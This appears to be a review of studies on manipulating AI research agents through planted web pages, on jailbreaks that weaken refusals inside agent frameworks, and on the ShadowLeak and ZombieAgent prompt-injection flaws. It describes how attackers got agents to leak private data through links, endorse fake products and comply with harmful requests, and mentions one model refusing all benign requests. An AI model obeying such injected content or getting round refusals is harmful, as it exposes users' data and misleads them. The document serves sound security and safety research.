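An attacker can easily put a false claim in front of a research agent by posting a forum comment. Attackers with more time can publish whole articles, fake reviews or made-up test results, including several pages that support one another. Researchers have studied such attacks closely on open agents, but the best-documented tests on live commercial products involved chatbots with ordinary web search or agents that operate a browser, not deep-research modes.

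### How much of a report a planted story can take over

*FORGE* tested gpt-researcher on 25 questions, ranging from trend forecasts to comparisons of technical methods. For each question, the researchers prepared a false story and five documents that together argued for it. One false story was that mainstream fusion research had failed and a fringe method had taken the lead. The planted documents competed with real search results for a fixed number of places, so a planted document reached the agent only if it outranked a real page.

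A yes-or-no measure of success would say little about a long report. The researchers instead had a language model extract 30 claims from each report and judge whether each one matched a claim in the planted documents. They gave more weight to claims that they expected to shape a reader's view, from 4 for a checkable fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic:

contamination = weight of matching claims ÷ weight of all claims

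A report containing only three accurate facts, weighted 4 each, and one planted framing claim, weighted 8, would have a contamination of 8 ÷ (4 + 4 + 4 + 8), or 40%. Only a quarter of its claims would have come from the attacker.

With five planted documents, contamination averaged 26.4%. That average could reflect a little contamination in every report or a lot in a few, so it is not the share of reports that the attack fooled. The researchers chose the weights in the contamination score without checking them against real readers, but five alternative weightings gave the same trends. Contamination varied greatly by type of question and was 35.1% for forecasts but 14.2% for comparisons of methods.

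The researchers then repeated the attack on two other open frameworks, using ten of the questions. They also tested their defence on all three frameworks. The defence keeps follow-up searches close to the user's question.

| Framework | Contamination, no defence | Contamination, with defence | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-researcher | 38.5% | 18.3% | 52.5% |
| DeerFlow | 15.9% | 6.6% | 58.3% |
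| Perplexica | 7.5% | 4.0% | 46.5% |

The same documents contaminated gpt-researcher's reports about five times as much as Perplexica's. Perplexica reads fewer pages and filters them more strictly, so for some questions hardly any planted documents got through. Results also varied widely across only ten questions, so the average is rough. The researchers describe their web results as an upper bound, because the simulation left out spam filtering and the preference search engines give to established sites.

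### Changing the criterion instead of praising the product

Luo and colleagues studied shopping advice in their 3,520 sandboxed runs. They invented five brands in each of 20 product categories, such as robot vacuums and portable power stations, and had a language model write 18 web pages per category. One product was clearly the best. The attacker could add three pages to promote the third-place product. The agent searched in three rounds and then named a top pick.

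The table shows how often the agent chose the attacker's product. For thinly covered topics, the researchers kept only six of the 18 ordinary pages.

| Attack | Well-covered topics | Thinly covered topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Pages that praise the product | 0% | 6% |
| The same pages plus an instruction to AI assistants | 5% | 1% |
| Pages that introduce an invented comparison criterion | 16% | 28% |

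The agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in at least 99% of reports, but almost never followed their advice, because most other sources favoured a different product. An invented criterion, such as a stability index for power stations, met no such opposition because no other page mentioned it. It appeared in at least 96% of reports.

In these results, agents cited promotional pages almost every time but rarely changed their recommendation, which makes a citation weaker evidence that a page influenced the answer. The Cornell Tech study could only count citations on Gemini, so its Gemini results don't show whether the cited pages changed the answers.

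Results varied widely by backbone model, even with the same framework and planted pages. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose the attacker's product in 2.5% of runs on well-covered topics and 7.5% on thinly covered ones, compared with 22.5% and 47.5% for Qwen3.8-Flash and 30% on both for Kimi-K3. All of DeepSeek's reports mentioned the invented criterion, but the criterion seldom determined the ranking. Someone who only searched for the attacker's phrase would therefore find DeepSeek's reports as contaminated as the others.

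Luo and colleagues say their experiment shows that the attack is feasible, not how often it would succeed on a real system. The 20 categories shared a collection of only 360 ordinary pages, and a simple keyword search engine ranked them. Because all the brands were invented, the models could not rely on what they already knew about a market. That knowledge probably gives commercial products some protection. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026), a separate study of 12 models, found that fake brands got into 22.8% of recommendations for phones and computers but 81.7% of those for restaurants, where models know fewer of the real names.

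The models in the experiment also ran with reasoning switched off, whereas OpenAI built its research product on a reasoning model. Other studies disagree on whether reasoning makes models easier or harder to fool. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested shopping agents on about 72,000 real web pages with planted ones mixed in. With reasoning on, Kimi-K3 endorsed a fake brand in 38.1% of runs, down from 47.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 34.2%, down from 50.3%. Luo and Chen found the opposite for two smaller models, which were fooled 9 and 18 percentage points more often with reasoning on.

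This may be because the agents in the first study could search again and open more pages, while the models in the second had to answer from a fixed set of ten. Reasoning may help an agent that can follow up a suspicion, but a model with nothing further to read may reason its way to a justification. This explanation is tentative because each study tested only two models in this way. Commercial research products are closer to the first case, so if the explanation is right, reasoning may help them too.

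### A defence that moved between frameworks but not between attacks

The defence in *FORGE* cut contamination by roughly half on all three frameworks, although their starting levels were far apart. This is the clearest sign of transfer in the laboratory evidence. Someone who had tested the defence only on gpt-researcher would have badly overestimated Perplexica's contamination but predicted the proportional reduction quite well.

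Luo and colleagues tested a related defence against their invented criterion. Qwen and DeepSeek, taken together, chose the attacker's product in 20% of runs both with and without the defence.

The attack and the measure of success differed from the original study's, and the defence was slightly different too, so this result should not be read as a failed replication. The original defence puts the user's question back into the agent's planning prompts, while the second laboratory's version scores each follow-up query by its similarity to the question and drops the least similar ones. This filter reduced the share of runs in which the agent searched for the invented criterion from 75.6% to 54.4%. But a query about the stability of power stations is similar to a question about which power station to buy, so most such queries passed. The agent had also often found the attacker's pages in its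 first round, before there were any follow-up queries to drop.

The other defences in the experiment were just as specific. A detector for injected instructions stopped the attack that used instructions but not the one that used an invented criterion, because it flagged none of the pages containing that criterion. Telling the agent to cross-check its sources cut the attacker's success from 20% to 8.8%. But when nobody was attacking, it also reduced how often the agent chose the best product from 100% of runs to 86.2%, mostly because the agent declined to choose. A vendor would notice that drop quickly, since users who are not under attack vastly outnumber those who are.

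### Commercial models inside researchers' own agents

Some studies come closer to commercial products by testing the models that vendors sell. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared 13 models, including several from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They ran the models in their own search agent, not in the Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT apps, and replaced some entries in saved Google results with planted ones. The 44 questions asked for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology. An attack counted as successful if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

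Success ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Taken alone, these figures suggest that users of Google's models should worry more than users of Anthropic's. But Luo and Chen tested some of the same models, and their ranking was the reverse:

| Model | Chen and colleagues | Luo and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 40.4% |
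| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 13.3% |

The two tests gave the models different tasks. Luo and Chen took real search results for 225 products and changed the main brand name in the top three pages to an invented one. This both added a fake brand and removed its strongest competitor from those pages. The models could not search further, and the manipulation counted as successful if the fake brand appeared anywhere in the answer. Chen and colleagues let the agent search again, and its later searches could return clean pages. They report that Claude often recognised the planted pages as a possible coordinated campaign and answered from the rest. That strategy works less well when the top three pages are ordinary articles with one name changed. Language probably explains little of the gap. Luo and Chen's main test used Chinese pages, but when they repeated part of it in English, the rates for eight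 of the 12 models stayed within ten percentage points of their earlier values.

A ranking of models from one research set-up did not hold in another, so there is little reason to expect it to hold in a commercial product, where the differences are larger.

Researchers also cannot apply a constant correction for the framework, because its effect varies by model and type of attack. When Chen and colleagues moved three models into OpenClaw, an open agent framework, with near-default settings, the attack success rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 20.1% to 12.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 31.4% to 34.1%. For attacks that imitated an official institution, Gemini's rate rose by 31.8 points.

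Even a very low attack success rate may hold for only one kind of task. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models which add-on a user should install for an AI agent. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost never been fooled by a fake product, recommended a fake add-on in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fake add-on in all ten, but it also refused to give a useful answer in all ten cases when there was no attack.

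Newer commercial models are still swayed by planted material. Bi and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent had seen such material. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the fake brand in 29.7% of these runs when the pages only asserted that it was good, and in 51.6% when they added fake ratings, certificates and customer feedback. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 33.3% and 46.8%. A prompt that warned of manipulation lowered Claude's rates to 17.2% and 33.3% but barely changed those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A vendor's hidden warning could therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model.

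### Tests on live products

Tests on live products avoid the problem of stand-ins, but they are few, and two of the main ones are old.

| Product | Mode | Planted material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot (2024) | Ordinary chat search | Web pages for invented cameras, with instructions to the AI | Recommended the camera 59.4% of the time, up from 34.0% without the instructions |
| Anthropic's Computer Use (2025) | Browser agent | Reddit posts that led to a fake shop | Gave away card details in 10 of 10 trials |
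| Chinese AI assistants (2026) | Chatbot answers | Fake reviews and rankings of an invented fitness tracker | Several named it among their top choices; no rate |

The camera test comes from Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They put pages for invented cameras on their own website and asked Bing Copilot to choose between these and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. With the planted instructions, Copilot recommended an unknown camera 59.4% of the time, slightly more often than the real ones (57.9%). The pages ranked too low for ordinary shoppers to find by accident, so the researchers had to name their website in the question. Real users would not do that, which means the 59.4% applies only once Copilot has found the page.

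Nestaas and colleagues also ran one test without naming a site. They added a note to their lab's GitHub page saying that the page was the only reliable source about the lab. Perplexity repeated the claim, and both Perplexity and Bing Copilot often failed to cite the lab's main website, although it was the top search result. So planted text could work through a normal search. However, the GitHub page already ranked highly for a narrow query, which is much easier to arrange than a high rank for "best camera".

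Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, targeted agents that click through websites and fill in forms. They posted on Reddit about a refrigerator that doesn't exist, with links to a fake shop. The agent handed over private details in all ten trials when it arrived through Reddit, but in none when the researchers sent it straight to the shop. This suggests that the agent trusted the shop because it trusted Reddit. With only ten trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 70%. The trials also began at the planted post, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to find it. A deep-research agent that only reads pages could not have filled in the form, though it might still have recommended the refrigerator.

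The most realistic test appeared on China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme on March 15, 2026, which showed how companies sell this kind of manipulation as a service. Bi and colleagues recount that investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices when asked about health bracelets. According to Luo and Chen, such companies could get a fake brand into the recommendations of mainstream Chinese assistants within hours. Unlike the camera and refrigerator tests, the Apollo-9 test covered the whole chain from publication to recommendation. But a television programme shows the attempts that worked, and nobody reported how many questions the chatbots answered without mentioning the tracker.

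Products can also be misled by material that was already online. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a developer who used ChatGPT code that came from an untrustworthy GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. They classed 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked search results as content farms or similar low-quality sites. They also asked an open model 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search reversed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

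### What live and laboratory tests agree on

Both kinds of test show that a system may recommend something that does not exist because a few web pages praise it. This holds for both commercial products and open agents, even when the pages contain no instructions. The broadcast is especially useful evidence about attacks without instructions, because its fake reviews were the same kind of material that the laboratory studies planted.

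The tests agree much less about which attacks work best. In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues found explicit instructions the most effective way to manipulate AI search. Two years later, Chen and colleagues found that hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average across their 13 models, while a fake authority combined with other pages citing it succeeded in 37.2%. Hidden instructions turn up on the live web, but current models seem to resist the simple ones fairly well. The old results from Bing Copilot and Computer Use therefore probably overstate what the same instructions would achieve now. Those results are less informative about false evidence, which current models still often accept.

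Plain promotion appears to have worked on the Chinese chatbots but almost never in the sandbox of Luo and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the definition of success, which was a place among the top choices in the broadcast but first place in the sandbox. But even counting second place, praise succeeded in at most 8% of sandbox runs. Competition may matter more. The sandbox agent read many pages that agreed on a better product, while a chatbot that reads a handful of results about health bracelets may find mostly the attacker's pages.

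The effect of a planted page's position also varies between systems, so an attacker who learned where to place a page in one would know little about the others. Luo and Chen found that a single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time when it came first, but that pages lower down had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of position. Nestaas and colleagues got Bing Copilot to promote a news site by putting instructions on another page, and this worked best when that page came last.

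### Would deep research dilute planted content or amplify it?

Deep research agents read many more pages than the chat search and browser agents in the live tests. Google's agent runs about 80 searches in a typical task, which could make a planted page a smaller share of what it reads or lead it to more planted pages.

Dong and colleagues provide the best evidence for dilution. They added one unreliable page to real search results in 300 test cases and compared three open agent designs. With GPT-4.1-mini as the backbone, the unsafe outcome occurred in 90.5% of runs when the agent searched once, 77.8% when it could choose to search up to three times, and 57.4% in a deep-research design. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had already fooled a small model. They tested no commercial agents and warn against reading the results as failure rates for deployed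 systems.

The benefit depended on the type of attack. Moving from a single search to the deep-research design cut the success rate of injected instructions from 88.9% to 9.4%, but that of misinformation only from 96.7% to 77.2%. Reading more pages seems to help the system ignore injected instructions, but it may still accept a false claim because no other page contradicts it.

The benefit also came from the number of searches, not from the deep-research design. When Dong and colleagues forced both multi-search designs to make nine searches, the simpler one failed in 36.7% of runs and the deep-research one in 46.2%. A "deep research" label therefore does not make a product safer; how many searches the product makes, and what they find, matters more.

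Bi and colleagues also found that agents using either of the two models they compared endorsed fake brands less often when they could search repeatedly than when they received one batch of pages. But the agents did not become clearly better at recognising why the planted evidence was unreliable. They seem to have reached better answers mainly because they had more to choose from, which would not help on a topic where most of the available pages are fake.

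The evidence for amplification comes from attacks that reach the agent's plan. *FORGE* tested the effects of the plan and the number of planted documents separately, and found that extra documents did little unless the agent was already asking the questions they answered. Contamination stayed at 14.1% when the number of planted documents was raised to five but the agent kept the sub-questions from a one-document run. When the agent used the sub-questions from a five-document run instead, contamination rose to 22.8% with one planted document and 29.5% with five.

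More rounds of research did not steadily increase total contamination, which stayed between 13% and 16% at every depth the researchers tried with three planted documents. Shallow reports presented the false story as an interpretation, but deeper ones increasingly stated it as fact, which would make the contamination harder for a reader to notice.

Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their invented criterion. On well-covered topics, Qwen and DeepSeek chose the attacker's product in 6.2% of runs after one round of searching and 12.5% after three, a difference of only a few runs. The share of reports that mentioned the criterion rose more clearly, from 65% to 95%.

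These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments gave the attacker different resources. Dong and colleagues planted a single page and showed it only in the first search, so later searches returned only real results. *FORGE* kept up to five related documents available throughout, so a follow-up search could find another one. The number of apparently separate sources also matters. Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same source made no difference, but when they planted one, two and three different sources that agreed, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases.

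One fake dishwasher review should be less likely to mislead a commercial research product than a chatbot, because the product's extra searches will find magazine tests, retailers and other owners. But for a little-known supplement, a new kind of gadget or a made-up technical standard, the attacker's pages may be the only ones that answer the product's follow-up questions, and running 80 searches would give it more chances to find them.

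## Do jailbreaks of open research agents work on commercial ones?

Outsiders can test jailbreaks on a commercial product more easily than they can test source poisoning, but the most detailed work is still on open agents. *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how models respond to harmful requests when used alone and when run inside a research agent. The first version of the paper, titled *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm*, tested only WebThinker, with six backbone models. A later revision added another open agent, an OpenAI model, a framework with built-in safeguards and Google's Gemini Deep Research, so the paper now provides some evidence about commercial products.

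The researchers mainly used StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests. They sent the plain requests to each model and each agent, then tried two attacks on the agents. Intent Hijack rewords a harmful request as an academic question. Plan Injection alters the agent's research plan so that it leads to more harmful detail. Researchers can replace an open agent's plan directly, but with a commercial product they have to influence it indirectly, through a feature that lets users review the plan or a web page that the agent reads. The paper gives no success rate for either route.

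### Three measures that disagree

The simplest measure in the paper searches each response for a fixed list of refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. The researchers also had a language model judge whether each response was a refusal, which gives a rate of judged compliance. Neither measure shows how dangerous an answer is, so Chen and colleagues added a harm score that runs from 0 to 5:

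harm score = R × W × (K + F) ÷ 2

R is 0 for a refusal and 1 for any substantive answer, and W is the danger of the request, rated from 0 to 5. K is how much useful knowledge the answer contains and F is how far it fulfils the harmful purpose, both rated from 0 to 1. For a request with a danger rating of 4, an answer with plenty of accurate background but little practical help (K = 0.8, F = 0.2) scores 2.0, the same as an answer with K and F both at 0.5.

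The measures can give very different success rates for the same reports. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests, Intent Hijack succeeded against WebThinker with the open model QwQ-32B in 4% of cases by the phrase list and 96% by the judge. The list includes "I must" and "harm reduction", which could easily appear in an academic report that answers the question. The phrase list can also overstate success. For the small model DeepResearcher-7B, it gave 89% on plain requests and the judge gave 22%, perhaps because a report can decline without using any of the listed phrases.

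Human experts also scored WebThinker's 313 StrongREJECT reports. Their ratings correlated much more strongly with the harm score (0.65) than with a simple success rate (0.16), so the harm score is probably the best of the three for long reports. But it also has a weakness, which shows up with stronger models.

### From WebThinker towards a product

The table shows the results on StrongREJECT.

| Backbone model | Framework | Harm score, alone | Harm score, in agent | Judged compliance, alone | Judged compliance, in agent | Judged compliance, with Intent Hijack |
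|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | WebThinker | 0.01 | 2.31 | 0% | 42% | 95% |
| QwQ-32B | MiroFlow | 0.01 | 2.03 | 0% | 16% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | WebThinker | 1.69 | 1.99 | 0% | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | NemoClaw | 0.00 | 1.26 | no data | no data | no data |
| Google's own | Gemini Deep Research | no data | no data | no data | no data | no data |

The comparison between QwQ-32B and GPT-5.4 is the most informative because both models ran in WebThinker on the same requests. The framework raised QwQ-32B's harm score by 2.30 points and its judged compliance by 42 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the increases were only 0.30 points and 10 percentage points, so a prediction based on QwQ-32B would have greatly overestimated the framework's effect.

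The two models' final scores are close only because GPT-5.4 already scored 1.69 on its own, although the judge found that it never complied. A refusal scores zero, so GPT-5.4 must often have written something substantive without counting as compliant. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes safe completions, a training method that aims for safe answers instead of outright refusals. If GPT-5.4 had similar training, it may have given general background and safety advice, which would earn points for knowledge. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8% of the paper's hazardous science questions, but its answers were the least harmful of the 19 ordinary language models tested. Some of the 1.69 therefore probably reflects harmless information.

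The rise of 0.30 could also be partly noise. When Chen and colleagues reran WebThinker and QwQ-32B with two other random seeds, the harm scores were 1.79 and 2.15 instead of the headline 2.31, which was the highest of eight runs with different seeds and settings. Those eight runs averaged 1.95. The increase in GPT-5.4's judged compliance is harder to dismiss as noise, because it amounts to about 31 reports from 313 requests (10%).

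Intent Hijack was much more effective on GPT-5.4, with judged compliance of 51%. However, the paper gives no result for GPT-5.4 alone on the reworded requests, so it is unclear how much the research agent contributed. The rewording might have worked just as well without it.

The next test used NemoClaw, a framework for production use whose safeguards mainly address risks such as data exfiltration rather than harmful writing. With GPT-5.4-mini as the backbone, it scored 1.26 on 60 of the requests. Comparing this result with GPT-5.4 in WebThinker can't isolate the effect of the model or the framework, because both changed. The paper's WebThinker score for GPT-5.4-mini would make a fairer comparison, but it is 1.99, identical to the larger GPT-5.4's score on all 313 requests, so it may be the same number reused. GPT-5.4-mini's score of 0.00 on its own is also surprisingly far from GPT-5.4's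 1.69.

The paper covers Gemini Deep Research only through case studies. The researchers submitted StrongREJECT requests several times and describe two of the resulting reports, both on ways of deceiving people. Neither was a refusal. One was an explanatory analysis that included details someone could misuse, and the other followed the harmful instructions directly. These cases show that the product can fail on plain requests, but not how often it fails, whether the same Gemini model would have refused outside the product, or how the product handles requests about weapons or disease.

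Other figures for what looks like the same set-up also differ. Judged compliance for WebThinker with QwQ-32B is 42% in the main results, 36% in the comparison with human experts and 8% in an experiment on the model's internal activity. For QwQ-32B alone, it is 0% in one table and 7% in another. The paper consistently finds more compliance from the agent than from the model alone, but how much more is uncertain even for the open agent.

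### Why research frameworks weaken refusals

To find out which part of the framework was responsible, Chen and colleagues added its features to QwQ-32B one at a time.

| Set-up | Harm score | Judged compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.01 | 7% |
| With a research role | 1.70 | 16% |
| With a role and web access | 1.99 | 19% |
| With a role, web access and long examples | 1.96 | 23% |
| Full WebThinker | 2.31 | 42% |

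The role accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total rise in the harm score. Judged compliance rises most at the end, when the work is split into many steps. Web access matters less on both measures. Removing it from the full agent lowered the harm score to 1.71 but left judged compliance about the same, which suggests that searching mainly makes a harmful report more detailed.

Another test measured the effect of a role's title separately from the effect of its work. By the phrase list, QwQ-32B complied with about 10% of harmful requests. Giving it a title such as "planner" or "writing assistant" raised this to between 13% and 22%. Giving it a specific task in that role, derived from the harmful request, raised it to between 51% and 76%. A task taken from a harmful request can look like ordinary research on its own.

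QwQ-32B's weights are public, so the researchers could also examine its internal activity. They trained simple classifiers to detect from it whether the model was inclined to refuse and whether the content was harmful. By the writing stage, the classifiers detected harmful content, but the refusal signal was still suppressed. When the researchers removed more of the refusal signal, judged compliance rose from 8% to 32%, which is evidence that the signal affects whether the model complies.

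This is good evidence that this type of weakness comes from the design of research agents, because commercial products also plan their work and divide it into steps. Luo and colleagues note that studies of browser agents and general-purpose agents also found weaker refusals than in ordinary chat. But a vendor can train its model for the research role, and QwQ-32B had no such training for its role in WebThinker.

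A vendor could also monitor the model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues built a monitor that stops the agent after repeated signs of harmful content, and it cut judged compliance from 42% to 5%. They did not measure how many legitimate reports it would stop. Outsiders could not add one to ChatGPT or Gemini because it needs access to the model's internals.

### What vendors report about refusals in research mode

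OpenAI did train its deep research model for the role, according to its February 2025 system card. It created safety data specific to browsing and trained the model further to refuse disallowed requests. The card reports that on a version of StrongREJECT that adds common jailbreaks to the requests, the model avoided unsafe output 93% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-4o and 99% for o1.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* comes closest to testing the same model without the research mode. It reports that o3 scored 97% on the same benchmark, so the research model failed more than twice as often (7% against 3%). Chen and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but deep research used an early version of o3 with different training, so the research mode may not be the cause. The figures also can't be compared directly with WebThinker's, because OpenAI used different prompts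 and its own grading.

Deep research did worse on harder tests. On the most difficult conversations from earlier testing of o3-mini, it avoided unsafe output only 50% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for o1. On requests for risky advice, such as help planning an attack, it scored 67%, similar to o1. These results are for the model, so they may not include the effect of the product's blocklist, classifiers and filters.

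The card does suggest how much safeguards can help with requests for private information about people. Deep research scored 96% on 55 hand-written examples of these requests and 98% on 200 synthetic ones. A version labelled "rails free", presumably without the added safeguards, scored 69% and 78%. An open agent without such safeguards would therefore be a poor guide to how the product handles these requests.

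Published results for research modes have been harder to find since then. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published even the original card weeks after the product's release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers deep research only as part of a later product that also includes a remote browser and other tools. By GPT-5, OpenAI considered its standard disallowed-content test so close to saturated that it "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed cards for Gemini's Computer Use and Deep Think versions, but none for Gemini Deep Research.

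### An independent test of commercial products

The best independent evidence on commercial systems comes from *SciHazard*, a study Li and colleagues published in July 2026. They wrote 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 fields, from chemistry to law, and put them without jailbreaks to ordinary models and to open and commercial research agents. The table shows the share of questions each system refused.

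| Backbone model | Alone | WebThinker | DeerFlow | Vendor's research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | no data | no data | 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 73.2% | 41.7% | 34.2% | no data |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 12.1% | 25.8% | no data |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.9% | 59.2% | 52.5% | no data |

OpenAI's own agent refused almost 50% fewer requests than o3 did alone. WebThinker, an open agent, had a very similar effect on o3-mini, so testing that combination would have been a good guide to OpenAI's product. But testing WebThinker with Qwen3.5 would have been a poor guide, because the agent reduced that model's refusals by less than six percentage points.

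Most of the research agents' refusal rates are multiples of 1/120, which suggests that Li and colleagues tested them on about 120 questions rather than all 2,400. Even with that few questions, the fall from 82% to 45% is too large to be due to chance. The research agent was also less cautious than o3 in general. It refused none of the harmless questions that mentioned dangerous subjects, whereas o3 refused 16.8%.

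The product's answers were less harmful on average than o3's, but overall harm rose because it answered far more questions. Li and colleagues scored harm from 0 to 5 by combining the severity of the question, how workable the answer was and how much it added to what the public could easily find. Among questions that got an answer, the average score fell from 3.37 for o3 to 2.93 for its research agent, while the overall score rose from 0.60 to 1.60. Chen and colleagues emphasised that research agents give more detailed harmful answers, but for this product the drop in refusals mattered more.

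Gemini's result is unclear because the reported numbers conflict. The paper gives a refusal rate of 63.1% for Gemini Deep Research, slightly higher than the 58.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini Deep Research's overall harm score of 1.86 and its score of 3.01 per answered question imply a refusal rate of only about 38%. The same calculation matches the reported refusal rates for the other research agents, so at least one number in Gemini's row is probably wrong. Depending on which one, the research mode either barely changed Gemini's refusal rate or cut it by about a third.

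### Newer models and adaptive attacks

Better training may eventually remove the effect on plain requests. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four OpenAI models with 50 harmful chemistry requests, both alone and inside five open frameworks for scientific work. They also used an adaptive attack that reworded each request based on the model's earlier replies. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they ran every attack on the model alone as well. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer in at least one of three attempts.

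| Backbone model | Plain requests, alone | Plain requests, in frameworks | Adaptive attack, alone | Adaptive attack, in frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

For GPT-6-Luna, no framework increased harmful answers to plain requests. However, the adaptive attack rarely worked on GPT-6-Luna alone but succeeded up to 30% of the time inside a framework. A vendor that tested only plain requests could therefore wrongly conclude that its newest model was equally safe inside an agent. Turning off tools or memory in two of the frameworks made little difference, so Lee and colleagues could not identify which component was responsible.

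Refusal rates were again a misleading measure of harm. GPT-6-Luna refused only 9% of plain requests inside DrugAgent, one of the five frameworks, compared with 46% on its own, yet it gave harmful answers slightly less often inside DrugAgent. Many of its answers there may have been incomplete or wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a safeguard as models improve.

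These frameworks are specialised scientific tools, and a language model, not chemists, judged the answers, so the percentages can't be used as estimates for ChatGPT or Gemini. None of the three academic studies reports a success rate for an adaptive attack on a commercial research product. However, OpenAI recruited outside testers before its 2025 system card, and they tried such tactics on deep research and got past some of its refusals.

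## What do disclosed vulnerabilities and real attacks show?

Much of the public evidence about live commercial products comes from security firms. Their best-documented case is ShadowLeak, a flaw that Radware found in ChatGPT's deep research agent in 2025. An email could make the agent send private information to a stranger.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an indirect prompt injection against an agent whose user has connected a Gmail account and switched on web search. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions that a person would not notice. When the user later asks for a report on the day's emails, the agent reads this one along with the rest. It then takes an employee's name and address from a different email and opens a web address that contains them.

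Opening that address is enough to leak the data, because the website receives the full address and commonly records it, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. A read-only agent can therefore still send information out. The rule that ChatGPT's deep research cannot write to connected apps would not have stopped this attack.

The ShadowLeak request also came from OpenAI's servers, so it never passed through the employer's network filters. In earlier leaks from AI assistants, such as EchoLeak, the user's own device loaded an image from the attacker's site, so those filters could have detected the request. Radware adds that OpenAI limited which sites could supply images, but Radware found no comparable limit on which pages the agent could open.

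### Failed attempts and a disputed success rate

Radware describes its failed attempts as well as its successful attack, which few security firms do. The agent refused a direct instruction to send personal data to an outside address, and it also refused when the email presented the transfer as the user's request. Even when the agent went along with the task, it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it.

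The researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and studied the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. Their next versions of the attack sometimes got the agent to open the address, but often without the private data. The successful version disguised the data so that later checks did not recognise it. ShadowLeak was thus an adaptive attack, and outsiders could adapt to the product using what it showed them, without seeing its code.

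Radware reports that the final version of the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests but does not say how many it ran. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, that worked 50% of the time, and it quotes the same user request as Radware. The two companies may have tested different versions, since Radware sent OpenAI an improved one the day after its first report. Both figures are high for an attack that needs only an email, but they apply to runs in which the agent had already found the email and the user had made a request that suited the attacker.

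Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on September 3. Radware made it public on September 18, according to *ShadowLeak* (Paganini, 2025). Users who had connected a mailbox were therefore exposed for about seven weeks after the report, and for an unknown time before it.

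No victim is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that there were none. The Record reports that Radware's researchers thought a business customer would find such a leak nearly impossible to detect. OpenAI might have been able to find one in its own records.

### What the first fix missed

Radware reported more flaws to OpenAI on September 26, eight days after disclosing ShadowLeak. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI had by then stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so the agent could open an address only exactly as it had received it. Radware found a way to leak information through unaltered addresses, so the fix had blocked one version of the attack but left the weakness in place.

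The new flaws affected ChatGPT beyond its research mode. One involved memory, the feature that carries facts about a user from one chat to the next. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected app, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected app afterward. In Radware's demonstration, a file the user shared with ChatGPT planted standing instructions in memory, and the leak then continued in later chats. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading health advice. In another demonstration, the attack collected email addresses from the user's inbox so the attacker could send the same message to the user's contacts.

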